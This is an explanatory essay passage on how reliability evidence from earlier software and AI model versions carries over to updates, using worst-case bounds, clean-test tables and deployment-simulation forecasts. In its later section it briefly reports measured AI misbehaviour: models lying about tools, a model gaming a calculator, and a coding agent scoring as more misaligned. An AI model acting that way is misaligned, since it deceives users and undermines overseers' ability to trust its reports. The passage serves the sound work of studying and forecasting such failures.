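Ordinary changes in what users ask seem to make forecasts less inaccurate than other changes do. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. The average error in the forecast rates was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent data. The bound based on w allows much larger errors, but it covers every possible failure, while this result covers 20 fairly common kinds.

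### What an update inherits

Deployment simulation tests the new model itself. Developers may also hope that the previous version's record in use justifies some confidence in the new one.

Littlewood and Strigini examined how repairing a single fault, the smallest kind of update, affects that confidence. Most models of software reliability assume that repairs work, but a bad repair could make the program less reliable by any amount. They conclude that the only way to regain confidence seems to be running the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. They also cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where another fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

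Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what an old record is worth to an assessor who is fairly confident that the new version is no worse. Let p be the old version's known failure rate and c the assessor's confidence. In the worst case, the new version fails as often as the old one with probability c, and fails every time with probability 1 − c. The chance that it fails on the next request is then

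1 − (1 − p) × c

If the company's old version fails once in 100,000 requests and the company is 99% confident that the update is no worse, the upper bound on the update's chance of failing on a request is about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, as in Bishop and colleagues' earlier result.

A fairly short test of the new version changes this a great deal. The table shows the results of the same worst-case method after 3,000 tests of the new version without a failure.

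| Confidence that the update is no worse | Worst-case chance that the next request fails, before tests | After 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 89,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 9,700 |

The clean tests make it very unlikely that the update fails often, and the old version's record supports a low failure rate if the update is no worse. Together they justify more confidence about the next request than the 3,000 tests alone, for which Laplace's rule gives a failure chance of 1 in 3,002. But the company needs evidence for its 99%, and the old version's good record does not by itself show that the engineers broke nothing.

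An assessor might instead use the old version's possible failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this gives optimistic results, although it looks cautious when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the assessor thought the old version equally likely to have no fault or a fault that causes one request in ten to fail. The update leaves any fault in place but reduces its failures to one in 3,000 requests. After 3,000 clean tests, an assessor who used the old prior would be practically certain that the new version was fault-free. There would still be a 27% chance that it had the fault, because the update made failures rare enough for the tests to miss.

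Retraining a neural network is a much larger change than repairing one fault, because it can alter billions of weights at once. D'Amour and colleagues found that even networks that differed only in random seed could behave differently on unusual inputs. Engineers therefore have little basis for saying that an update affected only the behaviour they meant to change.

### Models that keep changing

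An argument from 2026 extends this worry to AI safety research as a whole. Induction works well for swans and planets because they stay much the same while people observe them, but AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. By the time researchers have observed a model enough to draw a conclusion, its developer may have replaced it, so findings about safety go out of date quickly. The problem would get worse if AI systems took over more of the design of their successors.

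OpenAI's results support part of this argument. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and lying about tools became about three times as common. In OpenAI's pre-release tests as a coding agent, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the previous model's record contained no sign of it. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release, although they established this only after release.

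But evidence from older models was still useful. On average, the previous model's rates predicted the next model's at least as well as the simulation did. For most kinds of misbehaviour, rates also varied more from week to week within one model's release than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the model. The swan comparison therefore exaggerates how much new versions matter, at least within one developer's series over seven months.

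The argument also leaves out the fact that some parts of the evidence go out of date faster than others. A deployment simulation depends on users' requests staying similar, not on the model staying the same. Requests seem to change more slowly than models, since even WildChat's old conversations gave useful forecasts. A developer can therefore replace outdated observations just by running each new model on the same requests and grading its answers.

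This works for misbehaviour that occurs once in 10,000 or 100,000 answers. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs no more than once in 10 million answers, the rule of three requires 30 million answers without a failure. A new version needs another 30 million unless the developer can justify carrying over some of the old evidence. The simulation's accuracy is also inferred from a few cases. Williams and colleagues checked its forecasts for three releases in one series of models, and one forecast for the latest release was wrong by a factor of 21.
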